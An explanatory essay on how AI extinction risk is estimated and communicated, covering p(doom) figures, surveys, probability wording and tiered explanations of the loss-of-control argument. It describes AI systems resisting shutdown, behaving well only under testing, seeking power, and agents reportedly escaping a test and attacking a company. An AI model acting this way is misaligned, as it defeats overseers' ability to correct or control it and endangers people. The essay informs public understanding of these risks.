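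"Catastrophe" is used even more loosely. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, set the threshold at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of reaching that threshold by 2030 if business continues as usual. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so this "more than 10%" covers far smaller events than Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" for the end of humanity.

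The time frame of an estimate can also get lost. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, up to 2036. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives this period correctly in the text, but the summary at the top gives it as "this decade", which ends in about four years. That puts the same risk into less than half the time. The error may come from confusing Hubinger with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had spoken of "the end of the decade". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving any date.

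The same article mentions Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years, on the condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose that someone with this view thinks there is an even chance of such measures, and that they would cut the risk to 10%. That person's overall estimate is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

A headline that gave the 70% without its condition would overstate the likelihood by 30 points. It would also hide the practical point that governments and companies could lower the number. Some forecasters publish estimates both with and without a condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more large democracies slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median forecaster expects little change in the number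 of authoritarian states among the largest economies.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a more basic objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, which is that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove Hubinger wrong, because his figure allows for an almost 90% chance of it. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with any single day, but they make thousands of forecasts and can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days to which they gave a 10% chance, whereas nobody can run that check for extinction. A p(doom) is therefore a statement of how strongly a person believes a catastrophe will happen, and presenting it as a measurement is misleading.

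### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can at least put the same question to many people. AI Impacts has run four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about what probability they put on future advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. The question did not specify a time period. Other participants answered a version limited to the next 100 years, and their mean answer was 14.4%, compared with a mean of 16.2% for the version without the limit.

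The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts released the results only in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers to the question on extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The researchers answered a year and a half before the escaped agents of summer 2026, so the median's rise from 5% to 10% was not a reaction to them. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, so the rise could come from a change in who replied.

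Individual estimates vary widely around the median. VentureBeat reported that in the 2023 round, roughly half of the respondents gave more than 10% under some wordings, and one in ten gave at least 25% to outcomes in the range of extinction. The median also depends on which experts are asked. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who attend such a summit are presumably more worried than most, and people who dismiss the subject may be less likely to answer a survey about it.

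Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that the framing of the AI Impacts question itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. The critics have a point, since asking about extinction makes it seem like a real possibility. But it is hard to see how anyone could measure opinion about extinction without mentioning it, and respondents were free to answer zero.

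Someone who reads "10%" in a newspaper and then checks it with a chatbot may be getting the same survey result twice. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the answers centred on about 10%. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgments, because the models probably repeat what is in their training data, which includes the published expert polls.

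### Two pictures of AI

Part of the disagreement is about what advanced AI will be like. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, on how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. Experts who pictured AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Those who pictured an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

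Despite its title, Field's survey did not ask for probabilities, so it links these pictures of AI to general concern and only indirectly to p(doom). The pictures still affect p(doom), because someone who expects AI to be a tool with a working off switch will give one or two steps in the argument for loss of control a probability near zero. The product of all the probabilities is then near zero, however likely that person thinks the other steps are.

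Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the term for methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Professions also differed widely. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.3 for the off-switch statement and academics 2.9, but the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

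An expert can also think the danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it. Of Field's respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both. An audience that hears only "one expert says 1%, another says 50%" learns none of this. Explaining what each expert expects AI to be would tell them more than giving a more precise average.

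### Percentages and frequencies

People generally see a risk as lower when it is stated as a percentage rather than a frequency, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting numbers. "A 5% chance of death" seems milder than "1 in 20 people will die", and "5 in 100" seems worse than "1 in 20". For risks below 1%, the review favours frequencies, because 1 in 10,000 is easier to grasp than 0.01%. It advises against comparing "1 in 50" with "1 in 200", because readers have to notice that the larger number means the smaller risk. It suggests giving the figure in more than one way to counter the effects of format.

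Frequencies work better for medical risks than for extinction. When a doctor tells a patient that 5 in 100 people die from an operation, the figure describes deaths that hospitals can count. Extinctions can't be counted this way because there is only one humanity. Some people who hear "1 in 20" may picture one person in 20 dying, which would be about 415 million of the 8.3 billion now alive. That would be a catastrophe of unprecedented size, but most people would survive it. A speaker can avoid the confusion by asking the audience to imagine 100 worlds like ours, in five of which AI kills everyone. This picture is odd, but it is probably the clearest way to use a frequency here.

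### The climate panel's words

Experts often avoid numbers. In September 2026, Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Readers can't tell from "meaningful" whether he had raised his estimates since 2023.

In *AIS terminology proposal*, a researcher who writes as Egg Syntax (2024) recommends that AI safety researchers adopt the likelihood terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Each term has a defined numerical range. Egg Syntax argues that most laypeople who disagree with AI safety researchers are confused in good faith, and that the IPCC's terms have survived some thirty years of public controversy. The proposal is mainly for position papers and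 other public writing, and only for cases where a writer would have used a word rather than a number anyway. Egg Syntax agrees that giving the numerical range is often better.

The table sets the IPCC's main terms beside the nearest ones in ICD 203, the writing standard of the US intelligence agencies.

| IPCC term | IPCC range | Nearest US intelligence term | Its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certainly | 95–99% |
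| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC also has three optional terms: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). Its ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The two standards also conflict. A 40% chance is "unlikely" for an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" for a climate scientist, which could confuse a legislator who reads reports from both.

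Egg Syntax worries mainly about the ends of the scale, because AI safety researchers sometimes need to distinguish 99% from 99.99%. A more common problem for AI is lower on the scale, where two researchers can both call extinction "unlikely" under the IPCC's definitions even if one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 30%, six times as high. With 8.3 billion people now alive, 5% corresponds to 415 million expected deaths and 30% to about 2.5 billion.

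The word also leaves out how bad the outcome would be. "Rain is unlikely" is a reason to leave the umbrella at home, and "extinction is unlikely" has the same reassuring sound, although a 30% chance of it would be the worst news anyone had ever heard. Listeners partly correct for this. The psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people attach a higher number to the same phrase when the outcome is worse. But a speaker can't know how large a correction a given listener will make. (How small a chance of extinction would justify action is a separate question, and policymakers have to answer it whichever word they hear.)

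The IPCC's likelihood terms are also hard to borrow because the IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately and generally uses a likelihood term only when that confidence is high. No one has comparable grounds for confidence about AI catastrophe, so calling it "unlikely" in the IPCC's defined sense could suggest a process of measurement and review that doesn't exist.

### How readers interpret the words

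Readers often misinterpret the IPCC's probability terms. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and asked what probability the authors meant. In one study, people who saw only the words gave a best estimate within the IPCC's range 21% of the time. Access to the table of definitions didn't help (19%), while printing the range in the sentence raised the figure to 30%. The average estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", although the IPCC's definitions put the two at least 33 points apart. In another study, participants opened the table only one time in eight. People's views on climate change also affected how they interpreted the phrases.

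*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) summarises these results and then reports a larger test with the intelligence standard, whose ranges do not overlap. The researchers randomly assigned 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian, to one of four formats. Everyone read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse, and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the report writers meant.

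Wintle and colleagues measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, while the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges together cover 19 points, from 1 to 20, and they share the 10 points from 5 to 15. The overlap is 10/19, or about 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
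|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| The word, with a link to the table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| The word, with the range on screen when the mouse is over it | 40% | 65% |
| The word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over had little effect, largely because fewer than half of the people offered them used them. Even among those who did, the overlap reached only 44% and 49%. Brackets worked because readers could not avoid seeing the numbers. Even so, 18% of best estimates fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Participants had also signed up in advance to hear about a research project, so a general audience might do worse.

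"Unlikely", the word that matters most for AI, matched the official range least well. Negative phrases also draw attention to the possibility that the event won't happen. In a study that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given both phrases the same probability. "There is some possibility that AI will kill everyone" and "it is quite uncertain that AI will kill everyone" would presumably differ in the same way. A campaigner and an AI company could each choose the version they preferred without saying anything false.

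A writer who uses a likelihood word should put the range beside it, since readers will not look it up. Printing both ends of the range also seems to help. In a study that Wintle and colleagues mention, people understood "0–33%" better than "less than 33%". For AI, the range should come with its source, the outcome and the date. For example: "In a survey of 1,489 AI researchers in December 2024, half put the chance that AI will at some point cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 10% or more." This sentence is long, but readers can see whose opinion it is and that the researchers had no deadline in mind.

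### How the answer format changes the public's estimates

Format affects the answers people give as well as the messages they receive. In one dramatic example, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its forecasting tournament on existential risk, asking for their probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" after showing them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

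| Median answer for extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The second estimate for AI is 600,000 times lower than the first. The graduates appeared more worried than the tournament's superforecasters when they answered in percentages. The superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for AI. But the graduates rated extinction by AI as a third as likely as a given baby growing up to be president when they answered in odds.

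Most of these people had probably never put a number on extinction, so neither figure should be treated as the public's estimate. They may have wanted to say something like "possible, but very unlikely", which would be 1% or 2% on a percentage scale but odds of one in millions after examples about lightning and presidents. AI accounted for roughly half of the total risk in both versions (2% out of 5%, and 1 in 30 million out of 1 in 15 million), so people may judge how dangers compare more consistently than how large each one is.

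The institute changed both the answer format and the examples, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Participants in an online discussion suggested testing this by having some people answer in percentages after seeing examples of tiny probabilities (0.0003% for lightning), and others answer in odds after seeing everyday examples, such as a die landing on five. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, because they had already thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect would matter. If a change of format lowered the experts' answers a thousandfold, a median of 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

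### The Politico poll

In mid-September 2026, days after Hubinger's and Coxon's warnings, the polling firm Public First, working for Politico, asked 2,064 US adults about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. They answered in words, with 17% choosing "almost certain", 20% a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). These add up to 63%, which the article rounds up to "about two-thirds".

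That 63% includes both people who expect the end of humanity and people who think it very improbable. "Almost certain" describes a probability, and an intelligence analyst would use it for 95% or more. "Significant" and "moderate" describe a risk, which people judge partly by how bad the outcome is. A respondent who puts extinction at 2% might reasonably call that a significant risk, because everyone would die. Another might call 2% low and save "moderate" for 30%. The largest of the three groups chose the vaguest word. The question also had no date beyond "eventually" and no condition about regulation or a slowdown.

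Public First asked the same question in five other countries. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, an average of 12% across all six countries thought destruction almost certain, and between 22% and 33% in each country saw a very low risk or none. These comparisons are more reliable than the total if the translated words are about equally strong. Americans seem more inclined than average to pick the most extreme answer.

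It is harder to say whether American fear had grown. In October 2025 a Yahoo/YouGov survey found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The 63% eleven months later is ten points higher, but the second question would probably have drawn more people even on the same day, because someone can see a moderate risk of an event without thinking it even somewhat likely. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports that 30.4% answered "very plausible" and 33.3% "somewhat plausible". The total of 63.7% is almost the same as the Politico figure, but it doesn't show that researchers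 and the public agree, because something can be plausible at 5%, and a major risk to humanity may fall well short of destroying it.

A pollster could find out what respondents mean by these words by also asking some of them for a number, though the "1 in X" result suggests using at least two formats. The Politico poll offers one hint of how seriously respondents take a "moderate" risk. When asked to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% of Americans chose a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity and still did not choose a pause.

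## Explaining the argument at several depths

People who hear that Evan Hubinger puts the danger above 10% need the argument to understand why, but few will sit through the 13 minutes Nate Soares took to summarise it at Harvard. A tiered explanation makes the same claim at several depths, perhaps in a sentence for a headline, a paragraph for a leaflet and a long article for anyone who wants more. Many readers stop at the shortest version, so it has to be accurate on its own.

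### How to make one

The writer first chooses a single claim that is specific enough to argue for, such as "People could permanently lose control of AI systems, and everyone could die." "AI is dangerous" is too vague, because a longer version could be about anything from fraud to extinction.

The next job is to list the premises. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, summarises for a Harvard audience in 2022 an argument that he had made at length in a report. The report breaks the argument into six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold:

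- By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans (65%).
- People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive (40%).
- Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power in very damaging ways (65%).
- This will end with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered (40%).
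- That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The premises about incentives and the badness of the outcome are easy to explain, and Carlsmith was fairly sure of both. The premise about building systems with the right goals is much harder to explain and much less certain. A writer short of space will be tempted to cut it, but that makes the argument look stronger than it is. If each of five steps has a probability of 80%, their product is 33%, but a reader who sees only three of them gets 51%.

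A shorter version of the argument can leave out a premise that readers will correctly fill in for themselves, such as "human extinction would be bad", but it should keep a premise, even if it is hard to explain, when readers are likely to fill in something false. For example, most people know that programmers write instructions for computers, so a reader who hears nothing about training will probably assume that an AI system does what somebody told it to do.

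Finally, the writer compares the versions. Every claim in the short version should appear in the long one or follow from it. When shortening, it is easy to drop qualifiers such as "could", "future" and "some researchers", which turns a disputed possibility into a prediction.

### One sentence

The best-known one-sentence version is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in 2023. In 22 words, it calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

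The Statement doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, how likely this is, when it might happen or what anyone should do about it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, thought that a longer text could bury the main message and that "people might object to small details", according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). Another reason, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, is that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Meyer, more cynically, suspects that the lack of detail attracted company leaders, since the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. These explanations are compatible. All of them concern getting signatures, and hundreds of people won't sign a sentence that contains premises on which they disagree.

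The Center explained in a preamble that it wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the Statement. A later statement against building superintelligence for now gathered support in a similar way. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi counted 32,214 signatories. One of them was Soares, who would have worded the statement differently but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

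The headline of the Center for AI Safety's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) shows how a shorter version can claim too much. It put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the Statement calls only for a similar priority. A less likely danger could deserve that priority if its consequences were worse. The text below the headline is more careful. It refers to "advanced, future AI systems" and calls for action on harms AI already causes, though the Statement mentions neither.

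### Why people disagreed with the Statement

Soon after the Statement came out, researchers asked 1,101 US adults from an online recruitment platform whether they agreed with it and why. The researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and a comment could count under several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
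| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The Statement's wording probably encouraged the most common objection, that other problems mattered more. Many people who raised it specifically denied that AI was as serious as nuclear war or pandemics, but someone can think that and still want governments to reduce the risk from AI. Others brought up climate change, which the Statement doesn't mention. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half raised this objection, compared with 28% of the older half, though the researchers had not planned this comparison and wanted a larger study to confirm it.

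Two other objections concern things the Statement leaves out. It gives no date for the risk, and about a fifth of those who disagreed said that AI was not a threat yet. Hendrycks agreed with them about the present, saying in an interview reported by Cheddar that nobody was claiming that ChatGPT or GPT-4, then the most advanced models, posed such a risk. The Statement also omits how companies make AI systems, and some people objected that an AI can do only what its programmers tell it to do.

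A longer text might have answered these people's objections, but nobody in the survey read one, so the results can't show whether it would have. People may also have given reasons that merely sounded sensible for an opinion they already held. The survey is still useful to writers because people described their objections in their own words, while a true-or-false test detects only the mistakes its designers thought of.

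### Fewer words, or fewer ideas

Shortening an explanation is easier than reducing the number of ideas in it. In 2024, a writer on an online forum thought most explanations of AI risk for lay people were good, but argued that a few cut words while keeping every part of the argument. Newcomers then meet just as many strange ideas in less space, and can understand each word without understanding the sentence.

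The writer's first example was a four-step summary that packed too many concepts into one step. The suggested replacement has four simpler steps. First, people have mostly built technology by understanding how it works. Second, AI systems instead learn to produce the results engineers want, often without anyone knowing how they do it. Third, something nobody understands can behave in unexpected and unwanted ways. Fourth, if the system is powerful, the consequences could be catastrophic.

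The second example was a poster about the difference between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the poster, narrow AI learned chess by playing it, while AGI invented a chess program and used it as a tool. The writer's partner concluded that AGI was an AI that makes chess AIs. AGI could build other programs, but the poster needed to show that it can do many different things. The writer's version showed separate systems for chess, chemistry and coding on one side, and a single system that did several tasks on the other.

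In the third example, an orangutan used a stick to "control" juice while humans controlled the orangutan, followed by the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The writer found this use of "control" so strange that only people who already knew the argument would follow it. In the plainer rewrite, chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people are more intelligent and can destroy chimpanzees' habitats or put them in zoos.

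The four-step replacement is much easier to follow, but it leaves out goals. A reader could think the danger is a powerful machine that breaks down at random, and would reasonably ask why nobody turns it off. In the usual argument for loss of control, a system with a goal has reason to prevent people from turning it off. The writer followed the advice to remove parts of the argument, but removed one that many readers need.

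The writer had not tested any of this. One commenter, a drama teacher, doubted that even the improved versions were simple enough, and guessed that only 10 of about 100 regular acquaintances would understand them in 20 seconds.

### A conversation and a talk

The Center for AI Safety's guide *How to discuss AI Risks* reduces the argument to two sentences: many experts expect AI systems far smarter and more powerful than humans to arrive soon, and there is a good chance that "we won't be able to control what they do". A speaker can easily remember this, and the listener can ask about whatever is missing. The guide recommends listening first and admitting uncertainty, which suits a conversation, where the speaker can correct misunderstandings. On a poster, the same two sentences would leave readers to guess why a powerful system would do anything harmful.

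The guide also replaces technical terms with everyday ones, and some replacements change the meaning. It uses "keeping AIs under human control" for "AI alignment", but alignment is about what a system is trying to do, while control is about whether people can stop it. A badly aligned system in a locked laboratory is still under control. Fortune's (2026) one-sentence definition is longer but keeps more of the meaning. It describes misalignment as the risk that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps without anyone noticing until the system has more freedom or ability.

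Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had more time when he spoke at a reunion of his old college. In *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, Turner (2025) gives educated lay people five propositions: an AI system is far smarter than any person; it has goals; its goals conflict with human goals; a system that clever can exploit society's weaknesses to gain influence; and it does best by stopping people from getting in its way. He concludes that the system tries to gain massive influence "and succeeds, possibly killing us".

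The propositions on that slide are conditions under which disaster would follow, and the list needs the word "if" to show that. Without it, anyone who photographed only the slide would think Turner expected disaster. He answered the question of whether we are doomed with "Maybe, but probably not. But maybe", and called his estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction a gut feeling. He doesn't think giving an AI system the intended goals is an especially hard computer science problem. He worries more that nobody can test safety methods on superintelligent systems before they exist, and that companies in a race may neglect safety.

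In one sentence, Turner makes a point that the Center's two sentences lack. He explains that a superintelligent system could neglect human interests without disliking people, because any effort it spent on those interests would be effort it could not spend on its own goals. This rules out the common mistake of assuming that the system would have to be hostile.

### The same argument at three depths

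The five-step form of the loss-of-control argument doesn't explain why a system would resist correction. With that reason added, the premises are:

- Companies will build systems more capable than people.
- The systems will pursue goals.
- Training will not reliably give them the intended goals.
- A system with the wrong goal will have reason to resist correction.
- People will fail to notice or stop it in time.
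- The result could be human extinction.

Here is the argument in one sentence:

> AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and some researchers think that we could lose control of them for good and that everyone could die.

This version keeps the capability, the failure of control and the outcome. It leaves out the goals, the training and the reason to resist, so readers have to guess why the system would do harm. Many will think of a terrorist who misuses it or a machine that turns evil. Asking readers "What would make the system act against people?" would show which explanation they assumed. The question should be open-ended, since a list of answers would give the right one away.

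With four sentences, there is room for the missing cause:

> AI companies are trying to build systems that can do almost everything better than people. Engineers train these systems rather than writing out their goals, so a system may pursue a goal nobody intended. It could not reach that goal if people switched it off, so it would have reason to stop them, and it might be clever enough to succeed. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction, while others expect engineers to find and fix such problems in time.

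This version now includes all six premises, but it reduces the failure to notice or stop the system to a few words. It leaves out two supporting reasons: a system might behave well during tests, and competition might push companies to release it too early. Readers may therefore assume that a wrong goal would show up in testing. A suitable question is "If a system passes every safety test, does that prove it has the goals its makers wanted?" (under this argument, the answer is no).

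A full paragraph can include both reasons:

> Several companies are trying to build AI systems that can do almost everything better than people, including scientific research, persuasion and hacking. Engineers adjust such a system until it behaves well in training, rather than writing out its goals, so it may learn a goal that leads to good behavior only in training. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no risk of being switched off. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, even if it had no feelings about people. It might behave well during testing and differently once it had more freedom. Because companies are competing, they might release it before they understood it. If it were more capable than the people trying to stop it, it could take over things humans need to survive, and humanity could die out. Today's systems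 do not seem capable of this, and researchers disagree about whether future ones will be. Some doubt that trained systems will have stable goals, and others expect the first failures to be small enough to fix.

This keeps all the premises but gives no evidence for any of them and no probabilities. It also omits some reasons for optimism. Models that learn from human writing may interpret human values well, as Greg Kestin suggested at Harvard, and Turner mentions that many AI systems might keep one another in check. The likely misunderstanding is also different. The steps follow each other so smoothly that readers may take the paragraph for a proof. One could ask them, "If training did give systems the intended goals, would this argument still lead to extinction?" Readers who see that it would not have understood that the conclusion depends on every step. (People could still misuse such systems,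 but that is a different argument.)

Nobody has tried these texts or questions on readers, so the predicted misunderstandings are guesses.

### Analogies

An analogy saves space because listeners already know how part of it works. They also bring along whatever else they know about it.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what a more intelligent species does. The comparison correctly suggests that the stronger side can do great damage without hating the weaker one. But AI companies can design their systems, test them and decide whether to release them, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. Much of the case for optimism depends on that difference. The question about orangutans inventing humans is meant to add a designer to the comparison. One forum reader thought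 it went straight to the point, while another called it silly because orangutans never invented anyone.

Hendrycks compared the Statement's signatories to physicists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a nuclear bomb. This answers the objection that AI is not dangerous yet. But a bomb has no goals and goes off because somebody uses it, so the comparison suggests misuse more than loss of control.

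The Center's guide compares untested AI to cars without brakes and planes that nobody has properly tested. Most people will immediately accept the demand for testing, but they may also assume that a good inspection would be enough, since cars don't usually behave better when an inspector is present. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception, because their software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution until the test was over. They illustrate well how a system can pass a test and still behave badly in normal use. However, Volkswagen's engineers cheated, and the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on developers cheating.

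### Films

Audiences already draw analogies for AI from films. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics about the stories that dominate public discussion of AI. The interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They complained that films give AI a humanlike body, turn the story into a fight between humans and machines and hide the people who designed and ran the system. Viewers who never see those people have little reason to ask whether the company was careless.

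HAL fits the argument for loss of control better than a killer robot does. One scientist in the study described HAL's behaviour as "an error of specification", because the system ranked the mission above the lives of the crew. Such an error is close to the premise about wrong goals and doesn't require a humanlike body. But HAL speaks as if it had feelings, and an astronaut eventually shuts it down, so viewers may also remember that it could be switched off.

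Another scientist in the study suggested replacing the word "AI" with "software" in any story about AI and checking whether it still made sense. "The software put the mission ahead of the crew" passes this test, and "the software wanted to become a real boy" fails. The test is good at catching human emotions that a storyteller has added. But "the software resisted being switched off" also sounds odd, so an explainer who applied the test strictly would cut a premise the argument needs.

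Chubb and her colleagues interviewed experts rather than the public, so the study shows what experts think people learn from films. The interviews took place in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and the participants' views on what AI can do are now more dated than their remarks about how films portray it. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for humans as "absolute nonsense".

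The experts may also overestimate how much films lead people to dismiss the danger. Only 2.9% of those who disagreed with the 2023 Statement called the danger science fiction, and just two objected that AI has no body. A film reference can be useful if the speaker corrects it immediately, for example with "like HAL, except that nobody could reach the switch".

### Two published systems

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives governments a tiered explanation. The executive summary is three pages long, and each part has a full sentence as its heading. The main text is about 130 pages long, including eight on loss of control. A box of key information gives readers the main points of a section before they decide whether to read on.

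The executive summary covers loss of control in three sentences. It defines the risk as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It then says that current systems are not capable enough to pose this risk but are improving in relevant areas, and that models have become more likely to tell tests apart from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. These sentences are clear, and the word "current" ties the assessment to a particular time, as a date would have done in the 2023 Statement. But a minister who reads no further won't learn why a system would escape control, or that the outcome could be extinction.

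The definition also matters more than a quick reader would notice. Months after the summary appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and attacked another company. This did not prove Bengio and colleagues wrong, though someone who remembered only "outside anyone's control" might think it did. OpenAI was able to contain the agents, so there was a path to regaining control.

The headings cause a different problem. The paragraph on loss of control comes under "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing", but the introduction says that the evidence on risks from future AI capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The heading is true because it says "several" risks, but a person who reads only the headings could think that loss-of-control disasters had begun to happen. In a tiered document, a heading is the shortest version of the text below it, so it needs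 the same check.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, uses another arrangement for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book contains the whole core argument, and the free online supplement is for readers with a particular question or objection, according to MIRI's *Resources for Introduction*. The supplement has a page for each chapter, with answers to common questions and longer discussions of points the book could do without. MIRI doesn't expect anyone to read it straight through. Some questions are answered only in the book, and MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1* lists three, including whether machines can really become smarter than humans. People who come to the website without the book therefore find answers to detailed objections before they find some of the basic argument.

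The shortest version of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which many more people will see than will read a chapter. The title doesn't exaggerate their view, since they do mean that everyone would die, but it leaves out what "it" is. The book's claim is about superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding. Someone who knows only the title could think that Yudkowsky and Soares expect the next chatbot to kill everyone, or that they believe no method could ever be safe.

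No published study seems to have tested whether people understand either of these works better at one depth than at another. A few experiments, described below, have measured how reading an argument changes people's opinions, which is different from whether they understand it. MIRI invites readers to submit questions that the supplement hasn't answered. Those questions could show what confuses readers, but only readers who know they are confused will send one.

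## What reading an explanation does to people's views

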